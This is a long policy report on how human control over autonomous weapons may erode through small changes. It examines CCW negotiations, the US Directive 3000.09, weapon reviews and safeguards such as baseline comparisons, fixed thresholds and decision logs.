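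The result of the performance test can depend on whether errors are counted per strike or per mission. Suppose that 10 per cent of version 1's strikes hit the wrong object and that better software cuts this to 5 per cent in version 3. If operators approve every proposal, a mission with version 1 causes an average of 0.2 wrongful strikes (10 per cent of 2 strikes), and a mission with version 3 causes 1.2 (5 per cent of 24 strikes). Wrongful strikes per mission rise sixfold even though the error rate halves.

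Which figure matters depends on what the army would do without version 3, and tests on a range cannot show that. If it would have flown version 1 twelve times to make the same 24 strikes, 2.4 of them would have been wrongful, and using version 3 prevents half of those. But if the army attacks more often because version 3 makes attacking easier, more civilians may die even though the weapon is more accurate.

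Low error rates are also hard to prove. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 strike in 100 goes wrong, testers would need about 300 trials without an error, in conditions like those in which the weapon will be used. If the enemy then changes how it disguises its lorries, the result may no longer hold.

Humanitarian law applies to each attack separately, so good average performance does not excuse an unlawful attack. The performance test is therefore most useful for choosing between versions of a weapon that already pass the legal test. It deserves a lot of weight in that choice, especially for weapons that attack missiles or unoccupied equipment, because reducing mistakes is almost the only reason to demand more human involvement in those attacks.

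### A ban that does not vary with the mission

The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the draft's ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and proposes two more rules. The first would forbid developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The second would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

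The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. A fighter may be wounded or try to surrender, and the law protects him from that moment. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to armed groups, to criminals, and to policing, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

Its reason for the second rule is that an object's status can change. An army may use a civilian bus to carry soldiers and then return it, and a weapon that still treats the bus as a military vehicle will then attack civilians. A tank rarely stops being military, so the rule would allow an autonomous version of the munition to attack tanks, but it would probably exclude many of the lorries on a supply route.

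Bans of this sort resist gradual change better than most limits because a reviewer can check whether anyone has added people to the target library, and the answer does not depend on what crews have become used to. However, a ban may also rule out a harmless use, such as a gun that guards a fenced strip of land nobody may enter. The ICRC would say that even there someone may be lost or surrendering.

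The larger difficulty is that these rules apply only to autonomous weapons. In all three versions of the munition an operator approves every target, so it may escape the ban completely, depending largely on how the treaty defines such weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, the expert group's chair said on 4 September 2026 that the test is what a system is capable of doing. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function and had not adopted them. If the munition has a mode that skips approval, the definition covers it even if operators always approve targets. If it has no such mode, an army could keep version 3 outside the treaty by retaining an approval step that operators have no time to carry out properly.

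The chair also distinguished a class of targets from a specific group. A formation that the attackers themselves have identified is a specific group. A weapon that selects its own targets from all objects of some class is still an autonomous weapon. On that reading, a swarm sent against one known tank company might fall outside the definition, but a drone sent to find any supply lorry on a road would fall inside it.

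### Limits that depend on the operator or the mission

Bode and Watts derive three conditions for meaningful human control from their study of air defence. Operators must understand how the system makes its targeting decisions and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation around the target, and be able to scrutinise the system's decisions instead of just trusting them. Control is inadequate if any one of these conditions is not met, so giving the Patriot crews of 2003 more time might not have saved the Tornado, because the army had taught them to trust the system.

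These conditions suit the invented munition well because they apply whether or not the weapon counts as autonomous. Version 1 meets them if its operator is properly trained. Version 2 meets the third, with 30 seconds to spare, but it is less clear that one person can keep track of 25 square kilometres. Version 3 fails the third condition and almost certainly the second. The conditions contain no numbers, so an army still has to measure how long scrutiny takes. They also focus on the moment of attack, and would rule out some uses of automatic missile defences that most governments accept.

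Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default requires a person to choose the targets. In this case, it allows exceptions only for targets chosen during planning or for places without civilians. All three versions therefore break the rules on a shared road, which seems harsh for version 1, since its operator has five minutes per target. The advantage of a strict default is that someone has to argue for each exception, whereas under most other limits someone has to prove that control has fallen too far.

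The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not specify what role a human must play. A commander might reasonably decide that 25 seconds is enough time to approve a strike on an armoured column in an empty desert but far too little near a village. This standard adapts to circumstances more easily than any other limit discussed here. The United States accepts that approving strikes by reflex involves little judgment, but a commander who has worked with version 3 for a year may no longer consider a 25-second approval reflexive.

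| Limit | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross bans | Outside them, unless the munition can attack without approval | Same as version 1 | Same as version 1 |
| Bode and Watts's conditions | Met | Probably met | Not met |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini, shared road | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini, no civilians | Possible exception | Possible exception | Possible exception, though swarming calls for more control |
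| American standard | Probably acceptable | Probably acceptable | Depends on the commander and the mission |

Only Bode and Watts's conditions clearly separate version 2 from version 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules depend on the setting and the Red Cross bans on the type of target, and neither changes when an army gives one operator three times as many munitions. An army worried about gradual change could combine all three by forbidding autonomous attacks on people, requiring a special justification wherever there are civilians, and setting a minimum review time for every approval. If it relied on the American standard alone, it would have to write down what it considered appropriate before buying the next version.

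### How the wording on human control changed

States have tried to write a common limit in the CCW, and successive drafts became less strict. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft would have banned any system that lacked context-appropriate human control and judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 the chair asked delegations whether people could exercise such control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target".

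By December 2025 the draft no longer banned systems without control. It said instead that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" to comply with international law, and that states "should" ensure it through certain measures. These included a responsible chain of command, limits on the scale of the operation, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and a rule against the weapon significantly changing its own mission without a person's involvement.

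The chair had also moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on rules specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move lets supporters present human control as something these weapons need in addition to existing law, but it also lets opponents say that existing law does not require it.

In March 2026 the United States took the second position. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that the US delegation refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The delegation argued that existing law requires no such fixed formula and that one could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. This was narrower than the US position in 2022, when the country was one of 70 states behind a statement that people must exert "appropriate control, judgment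 and involvement", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Could Intensify Wars; US Backs Limits*.

The chair made more cuts in the last week of talks, including a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other things. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. He therefore left the matter to possible future negotiations.

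The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and restricts systems that cannot comply. But states including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The text no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and it covers only humanitarian law, whereas earlier drafts covered all international law.

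Keeping the reference to ethics would probably have changed little in practice. Deleting predictability and reliability matters more. The legal test depends on both, since nobody can foresee the effects of a weapon that behaves erratically. Deleting design is a problem for anyone who argues that control has moved to the designers, because designers would then need rules more than operators do.

Delegates also disagree about the remaining wording. Several use the phrase "control and human judgment", in which "human" may describe only the judgment. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to apply "human" to both. Italy told the September preparatory meeting that people exercise this judgment and control "directly or indirectly", answering yes to the chair's 2025 question. Türkiye, which joined the consensus, stated for the record that the phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing law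 and does not require constant direct control in every phase.

Under the December draft, states were to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. In September, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the points that were missing or needed more work, and the United States said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications.

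No state had accepted the earlier drafts as binding, so the slight weakening from each draft to the next did not lower an accepted standard, as a slippery slope would. In September the parties, including Russia and the United States, agreed on the need for human judgment and on a definition, which the American delegate noted they had long failed to agree on. They reached agreement by choosing wording that each government can apply in its own way, and that wording would not prevent version 3.

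### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group sent its report to the CCW's Review Conference, which takes place every five years. At the previous one, in December 2021, Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking treaty negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The United States proposed two years of work on a voluntary code of conduct, but this found little support. The parties settled for ten more days of discussion.

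Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules before the 2026 conference. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Any one of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision.

In a compromise reached early on 21 November, the parties agreed to develop an instrument because, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" one. The experts have two years, and Anews reports that they may recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that a binding instrument was still possible. Campaigners quoted in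 CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* called the mandate watered down.

Support for a treaty has grown, but the published totals measure different things. In 2021 Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries that wanted new law. By September 2026 it counted 76 that wanted to move to negotiations. Of these, 70 were parties to the CCW, a majority of its members.

No state can veto a resolution in the UN General Assembly, but a vote for one on autonomous weapons is not necessarily a vote for a binding treaty. In 2025, 156 states voted for such a resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), but the campaign described the text as modest and as not prejudging the experts' work. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes that resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument",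 a term that leaves open whether the result would be binding.

### Why governments disagree

At the September meeting Austria gave the fullest case for binding rules. It said that humans must always remain in control, and that without clear law each country would adopt its own interpretation, which could undermine international law. It argued that a protocol could "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable". Austria also thought another round of discussion would resolve nothing, because only working towards a concrete result would settle the disagreements left over from September. Panama was so doubtful about more talks without negotiations that it proposed limiting them to five days.

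Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots gave a reason for acting soon that closely resembles Bode and Huelss's theory, in which practice sets standards. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty's Carolyn Horn urges states to act before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice". If the theory is right, military practice will continue to set standards during two more years of talks.

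Russia told the September meeting that existing humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It called human control important for complying with the law, but said states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves. A government that takes this position can endorse human control and still field version 3, because it decides for itself what control requires.

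The United States was more conciliatory in September than in March. It praised the group's explanation of control and human judgment, and wanted further work on how existing rules apply and what measures would help states follow them. It asked for a mandate of several years, with more sessions, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These exchanges could reveal information that armed forces now keep secret, such as how many weapons one operator supervises. They could also turn existing practice into the benchmark, particularly if the countries with the most autonomous weapons have the most practice to report.

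The two sides differ less over weapons that plainly break the law, since everyone says these are already illegal. A new treaty would make the most difference to weapons that might be used lawfully but that many governments want to ban anyway, such as those that target people. Those who say existing law is sufficient for these weapons assume, in answer to the moral test, that a lawful death needs no further justification.

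Other governments do not fit neatly into two camps. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China holds that these weapons must remain under meaningful human control. In September, however, it asked only for a mandate acceptable to everyone. India wanted more deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye opposed any step towards a binding instrument. South Africa wanted negotiations but cautioned against moving them to another forum.

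Moving the negotiations to an independent process is still the obvious alternative. Human Rights Watch noted in 2021 that governments had negotiated the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions this way. Such a process could produce a treaty that includes the Red Cross bans in full, because no single state could remove them. The treaty would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, and supporters would have to hope that it influenced them anyway.

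### What the public accepts

Public opinion has a small place in the law. The December draft repeats the Martens clause, an old principle that "the dictates of public conscience" still protect people in war where no treaty covers a case. Campaigners argue that the clause counts against autonomous weapons if most people find them abhorrent.

Polls give this argument some support. Ipsos surveyed adults for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 26 countries in 2018 and 28 countries at the end of 2020, and about three in five opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in both surveys. But respondents were reacting to a general description of weapons without human involvement. Their answers are weak evidence of whether they would accept giving an operator 25 seconds per target, which is the kind of change that armed forces are more likely to make.

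Public opposition to autonomous weapons also depends on the circumstances. In two survey experiments reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate*, Horowitz (2016) found that Americans were more supportive of developing these weapons when they feared that other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them when this would protect American troops. If views shift this much with the framing of a question, one poll is poor evidence of a settled public conscience.

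It is harder to establish whether acceptance grows as armed forces use such weapons. The two Ipsos results barely differ, but they come from different sets of countries and predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, after which AI-guided drones became far more familiar. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people, or at least people in the same countries, the same question before and after such weapons entered service.

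They would also have to separate the effect of using autonomous weapons from the effect of fearing an adversary's, because the two tend to occur together. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets, and quotes one of them as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That official was worried about other countries' weapons and did not claim that experience had shown Britain's own to be safe. If voters reason the same way, support for autonomous weapons could rise in countries that have never used them, and fall again if the threat receded.

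## National rules and the review of new versions

A new version of a weapon normally reaches its crews only after national officials approve it. Those officials can catch gradual change only if they are required to examine the right changes and compare each one with a fixed baseline. Their own rules may also loosen. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, which publishes its main rule on autonomy in weapons.

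### What a weapon review asks

States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons and methods of warfare under its Article 36. When they study, develop, acquire or adopt one, they must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews.

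The International Committee of the Red Cross published a guide to these reviews in 2006. Reviewers establish what the weapon does and how the force intends to use it, because a munition that is lawful against ships in open water may be unlawful in a town. They gather technical evidence, such as test results on accuracy and reliability, and check whether any treaty bans this kind of weapon. If none does, they apply the general rules, including distinction and proportionality. They can approve the weapon, approve it with conditions, or reject it.

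With an autonomous weapon, reviewers also need to know whether its users could foresee and limit its effects well enough to follow those rules. Accuracy figures are not enough to judge this, so reviewers have to find out how long the weapon can search, what it does when the radio link fails, and what the operator can see and stop.

For autonomous weapons that need approval from senior officials, the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a preliminary legal review before formal development begins and another legal review before the weapon enters operational use. The early review is useful because engineers can still add an abort command or a timer fairly cheaply.

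However, legal reviews assess whether a weapon is lawful and are not designed to catch gradual change. Reviewers could in good faith approve five versions in a row while the operator went from choosing targets to watching a screen. They would notice the change only by checking the files from earlier reviews, which outsiders usually cannot do because Article 36 does not oblige states to publish their findings.

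### When an update counts as a new weapon

The Red Cross guide extends the duty to review to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and to weapons that change after passing a review. Officials still have to judge whether an update alters a weapon's function. Few would dispute that adding a warhead to a surveillance drone does, but a patch that improves image recognition is a much less obvious case.

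The Pentagon's directive gives testers a more exact method. It treats a weapon as a system that moves between operating states, which might include searching, waiting for approval and attacking. A "state transition matrix" describes how the system can move between them. After the first round of operational tests, testers check whether later changes have degraded critical safety features or created new operating states. A change to the matrix may lead to new tests of the whole system.

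Suppose an update let a munition go straight from searching to attacking. The matrix would change, and testers could see this whatever the developers called the update. But if a commander gave one operator 12 munitions instead of 4, each munition would have the same states as before. A test of the munition alone would not detect the change, although the operator would have only a third as much time for each target.

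Software that keeps learning is harder to review. Developers often retrain it away from the battlefield, perhaps on recent combat footage, and then send out a new version. Testers can examine each version before release if they have time. The operator test with rare planted errors took nearly 19 hours of reviewing, so repeating it for weekly updates would take about 975 hours a year. If testers skipped most of those rounds, they would be assuming that updates that improved the software overall had not made it worse at recognising, say, ambulances.

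Weapons that adjust themselves in use pose a different problem, because they no longer match what reviewers approved. After a month, two munitions of the same model might behave differently. One answer is to approve limits on what the weapon can change, rather than a particular version of its software. For example, reviewers could allow it to learn better routes but not to change what it accepts as a target.

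The directive deals with this partly through monitoring. Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. Tests must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming is a safeguard, but it also makes it easier to release changes that no one has examined closely. A general Pentagon software rule that took effect in September 2026 may help investigators later. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, teams that use AI to write or test software must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

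### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

Both versions of the American directive use the same central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Garamone (2023) wrote in an official Pentagon article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the directive's core had not changed. Michael Horowitz, the scholar of automation bias, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the update at the time and called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

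In 2012 the directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention by a "human operator", according to the wording the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. The 2023 version dropped the word "human", but this did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

The directive relies mainly on senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. They must verify, among other things, that its design allows appropriate human judgment, that it accounts for risks to non-targets, and that it will finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or ask the operator for more input. A similar group must approve the weapon again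 before it enters service, based on completed tests and training.

Many weapons never go through this review. The 2023 directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode, and supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they attack objects rather than people. It also exempts supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles, and non-lethal attacks on equipment, such as jamming. The 2012 text exempted the defence of staffed installations and crewed platforms but not of uncrewed vehicles, so the written limit has moved slightly. As armed forces deploy more drones and robot boats, the exemption for weapons that guard them will cover more systems.

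The directive excludes some systems, including mines, munitions that an operator guides by hand or by wire, and cyber weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that he believed the cyber exclusion dated from 2012 and that other policies govern cyber weapons.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) considers this a significant loophole. The military is most likely to want a waiver during a war, when it needs weapons quickly. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative provision in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, would require notice of such waivers.

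Human Rights Watch quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. That could mean that the Pentagon was developing nothing that needed it, that every candidate fitted an exemption, or that the review discouraged people from developing such weapons. According to Lawfare, some leaders in the department had read the 2012 directive as a de facto barrier to autonomous weapons.

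The 2023 version made that reading harder to defend. It came with a flowchart and a working group that advises programmes on whether they need approval. Breaking Defense reported that these turned a vague process into "a clear procedure you can actually do", and Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought they were meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". An Arms Control Association article also concluded that the new version was apparently intended to make approval easier.

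The standard kept its wording, one exemption grew, and people probably came to see the review as a way to get systems approved rather than as an obstacle. That change in interpretation could have had more effect than the edits. It is not obviously bad, since a review catches more problems when programmes use it than when they avoid it, but it did remove some of the caution that the unclear older text had produced.

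### What sends a modified weapon back for review

A weapon that becomes autonomous through modification needs a senior review unless it is exempt. An autonomous weapon that has already passed review needs another if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those reviewed, so that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

| Change | New senior review under the 2023 directive? |
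|---|---|
| A munition that needed approval for each attack can now attack without it | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| An approved autonomous munition receives new recognition software | Yes, if substantially different and outside the earlier approval |
| It may now attack lorries as well as tanks | Yes, on the same condition |
| It moves from desert to towns | Yes, on the same condition |
| It can search for twice as long | Not listed, but may fall outside the approved mission |
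| Its supervisor has 25 seconds to veto a strike instead of 75 | Not listed |
| One person supervises 12 munitions instead of 4 | Not listed |

The list covers the machine and its surroundings far better than it covers the operator. Officials consider the operator's role when they first approve the weapon, and the services must periodically review training and doctrine. But if operators later have less time or a heavier workload, that change does not by itself reopen the approval.

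The senior officials would not review the hypothetical munition with three versions. Its operator approves every target, so it counts as semi-autonomous as long as no mode skips that step. Version 3 would still need the ordinary legal review, tests and purchasing decisions, and it would still have to meet the standard of appropriate judgment. Officials with less authority, and probably less time, would decide whether to object to 25 seconds per target.

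When a modified weapon does need the review, the directive has officials compare it with what they last approved, which is a better baseline than the version in service. Suppose they approve a munition for attacking tanks, and successive updates add armoured personnel carriers, then fuel lorries, then any lorry. Each update resembles the one before it, but lorries are plainly outside an approval for tanks. The weakness is that once officials approve attacks on lorries, they compare later changes with that approval.

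The armed service that wants the weapon also makes the first judgment about whether a change is substantial, and the working group gives advice only when asked. The service must, however, document why an exemption applies, both before development and before fielding. Congress could learn a good deal by comparing those determinations.

### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine changed before the directive did. Bloomberg's report, republished by NDTV, describes the forecast that AI will initiate actions while people monitor them. It also quotes the doctrine's new chapter, which states that the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine's previous update was in September 2024, and only the 2018 edition is public.

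However, the doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and it makes commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks whatever tools they use. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson described the revisions as significant and the product of several years' work.

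The directive still governs permission to field autonomous weapons, but the new edition of the doctrine changes the written expectation of human control. Staff officers who learn targeting from it will learn that humans currently approve each action and are likely to move to monitoring next. Bode and Huelss expect standards to shift through professional texts of this kind. Evidence from operations, such as new orders or console settings, would be needed to show that practice had also changed.

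### The order for a new directive

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026, so a new Directive 3000.09 was due by 3 September. Just Security still described the update as pending in late July. No new directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest known text, and what will change is not known outside the government. The Pentagon may have issued a directive without publishing it, since the April doctrine also stayed out of view for weeks, but it would still have to notify Congress.

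In the memorandum, the White House asks that the directive ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and that it fit a wider policy of removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. That policy also requires rigorous testing and holds commanders accountable. The memorandum never uses the phrase "human judgment", and "human oversight" appears only in a complaint that competitors neglect it.

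It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed", which is looser than any ordinary idea of controlling a weapon. A unit could meet that definition by studying a night's strikes and correcting the software the next morning. The definition covers every kind of AI in national security, including systems that are never used near a target, so it would be unfair to read it as a new standard for weapons. But if the new directive used it in place of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the written limit would be much weaker.

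Officials' descriptions of the current text do not reliably indicate what the next one will preserve. A defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had earlier pointed out that the directive contained no such requirement and that Pentagon policy never used the phrase "in the loop". The 2023 text does not use it either. People who think the rule already guarantees a human in the loop have no reason to ask for that guarantee in the new version.

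### Fewer reviewers and shorter deadlines

A written limit can remain unchanged while the effort to apply it shrinks. The 2023 directive ties AI in weapons to the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy. In the Government Accountability Office's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI tenets, KJZZ reports. The group that helps teach those tenets was authorised to have ten staff in 2023 but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The ten projects are a small part of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, so the survey points to a problem that may be wider but does not measure how common it is.

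Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has shortened the reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memorandum he signed on 28 September 2026 sets a target of 10 days for a legal review once the reviewers have the necessary information. Officials may grant interim approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk, and must count delay itself as a risk. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that Hegseth reissued the memorandum in November.

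This is reasonable because a base without a working defence may lose people while it waits for paperwork, and one service gains little by repeating another's test. In its announcement, the Pentagon adds that the rules on when forces may use these weapons stay the same (*Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer).

A supervised weapon that defends a base by attacking drones is often exempt from the senior review, which leaves mainly the legal and safety reviews. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". A series of small changes could therefore avoid a new review if officials compare each version with the previous one instead of the one originally reviewed. The memorandum also requires officials to send a joint task force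 a written reason for every refusal, so an official with ten days to decide a doubtful case will probably find it easier to approve than to refuse.

Hegseth is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants it to have some of the powers of an armed service. Under the 2023 directive, the military departments, the special operations command and the defence agencies must submit weapons for senior review. If the new command develops its own weapons, the next directive should explicitly require it to do the same.

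### Congress and the contractors

NOTUS reports that the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would require "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" when the armed forces plan attacks with AI. It would also bar AI from deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. The bill had not reached the Senate floor at the time of the NOTUS report.

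If passed, the draft would tighten the rules in two ways. It would apply the standard to planning, where decision-support systems are used and a directive about weapons applies less, and it would stop a defence secretary from dropping the standard by himself. But the draft does not specify what the judgment should consist of. Congress would fix the phrase in law and leave its interpretation to the people who interpret it now, where gradual changes in meaning are hardest to see. Horowitz told NOTUS that he worried less about the directive than others did, because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons, and that Congress could make a difference by putting the human's central role into law.

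A supplier's contract can also set a limit. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive argued that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The report adds that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model in an autonomous weapon. In January, the Pentagon had ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. NSPM-11 later required that no company be able to block or disable AI that the armed forces depend on.

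The government argues that elected and accountable officials, not a software firm, should decide how the country fights. This is a strong argument about who should set the limit. It also means a limit that once existed outside the Pentagon can now exist only inside it, and the Pentagon's own text on the subject is being revised.

### Britain's policy of 2022

In June 2022, Britain's Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a policy paper on military AI that called for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting limits on its operation beforehand. The policy thus allows control to move from operators to planners.

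In 2014 a minister gave an assurance that a person had to authorise even Phalanx to fire. The minister was describing what crews did with one gun, while the policy covers what might be acceptable for any weapon. The assurance sounds stricter, but both statements can be true, and they should not be presented as a change in policy over time.

Semafor reported that by 2026 British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. The 2022 paper already allows for weapons that select their own targets, so the requirement must rest mainly on practice, or on a stricter reading of the policy than its wording demands. Ministers could therefore drop it without changing the published text. Britain may still decide to keep the requirement, but someone who read only the published text would not learn of either decision.

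### Comparing each version with the first

The American procedure would need only a modest addition to catch gradual change. Each request for approval could compare the control parameters of the first version officials approved, the latest version they approved, and the version under review. Officials could still approve the new version, but they would be knowingly accepting the total change since the first version as well as the latest step.

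Armed forces could avoid this comparison by giving a weapon a new name and starting a new file. Reviewers should therefore compare a new weapon with the one it replaces, whatever their names. A more serious objection is that an old limit may no longer be needed. If a better camera lets an operator assess a target in 20 seconds instead of 45, shortening the review time does not reduce control. Such changes are still allowed under the comparison, but the force has to produce test results that justify them.

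The comparison would do little good if it covered only autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons need it at least as much, because a force can reduce an operator's role to a formality while keeping the approval step.

### Thresholds that force a human decision

A fixed threshold works even if nobody remembers the first version. Some thresholds apply to the crew's working conditions. In version 2 of the invented munition, each operator handles 4 munitions and has 75 seconds per target. Raising the number to 6 leaves 50 seconds, still enough for a 45-second review. Then a better sensor raises the number of targets each munition proposes in ten minutes from 2 to 3, which leaves the operator 33 seconds. This second change would have breached a minimum of 45 seconds per target but not a cap of six munitions per operator, because only the sensor changed.

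Other thresholds can be built into the weapon, so that it stops for human approval if it reaches the edge of its area, detects people near the target or cannot classify an object with confidence. The American directive already has such a rule for attacks that exceed the intended time or area, though the commander sets the limits. Triggers based on the software's confidence are the weakest, because they fail when the software assigns high confidence to a wrong classification. An outdated record like the one for the school in Minab would not have activated such a trigger.

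Strict thresholds also fail under pressure, as the Air Force's permission rule for Patriot probably would have in a heavy missile attack. To keep the threshold from being reset during the first emergency, a force does better to write exceptions in advance, such as one for incoming ballistic missiles, and to let only the officials who approved the weapon loosen the threshold further.

### Recording who decided what

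The compulsory checkpoints and decision records in Annett and Giordano's model of command would help show how humans exercised control early on. When a commander sets the limits before launch, nothing at the moment of attack shows that decision unless it was recorded.

A useful log would record what the operator saw, how long the review took, whether the operator approved or refused, and which software version and mode were running. It should also name whoever decided how many weapons that operator would handle. Without that name, the log of a bad strike would identify only the operator who had 25 seconds for the review, and not the commander who allotted that time.

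Logs would provide much of the information missing from the public debate, at least to auditors with clearance. If typical review times fell from 50 seconds to 12 over two years while the manual stayed the same, auditors could tell that practice had changed and when. But review times don't show what an operator was thinking. An operator might approve quickly because of long experience or habit, or slowly because they were answering the radio. Auditors can use the logs to decide where to run a test with planted errors.

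The checkpoints are less reliable than the records because a commander can skip them if nothing enforces them. Software could block the next step until the checkpoint is completed, but someone will ask for an override, and the log needs to record each use of it. Under the counter-drone memorandum, approving is easier than refusing because officials must explain refusals more carefully. Requiring equally careful written reasons for approvals would remove that advantage.

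### Revising the rules on a schedule

According to Lawfare, the 2012 directive had a ten-year term, and its expiry prompted the January 2023 update. Annett and Giordano want a revision every two to three years, and NSPM-11 orders a review every year. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that new technology can make a policy outdated within six months. If he is right, even a yearly review is too slow to keep the rules current, and they will not restrain anyone once everyone considers them obsolete.

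Because each review starts from the previous year's text, a rule could weaken in small steps, just as the time operators have to veto can shrink. Directive 3000.09 doesn't guarantee operators a set time, so any loosening would have to happen through new exemptions and broader readings, whose combined effect is harder to measure. The first reviews will also take place under a policy whose declared aim is faster adoption.

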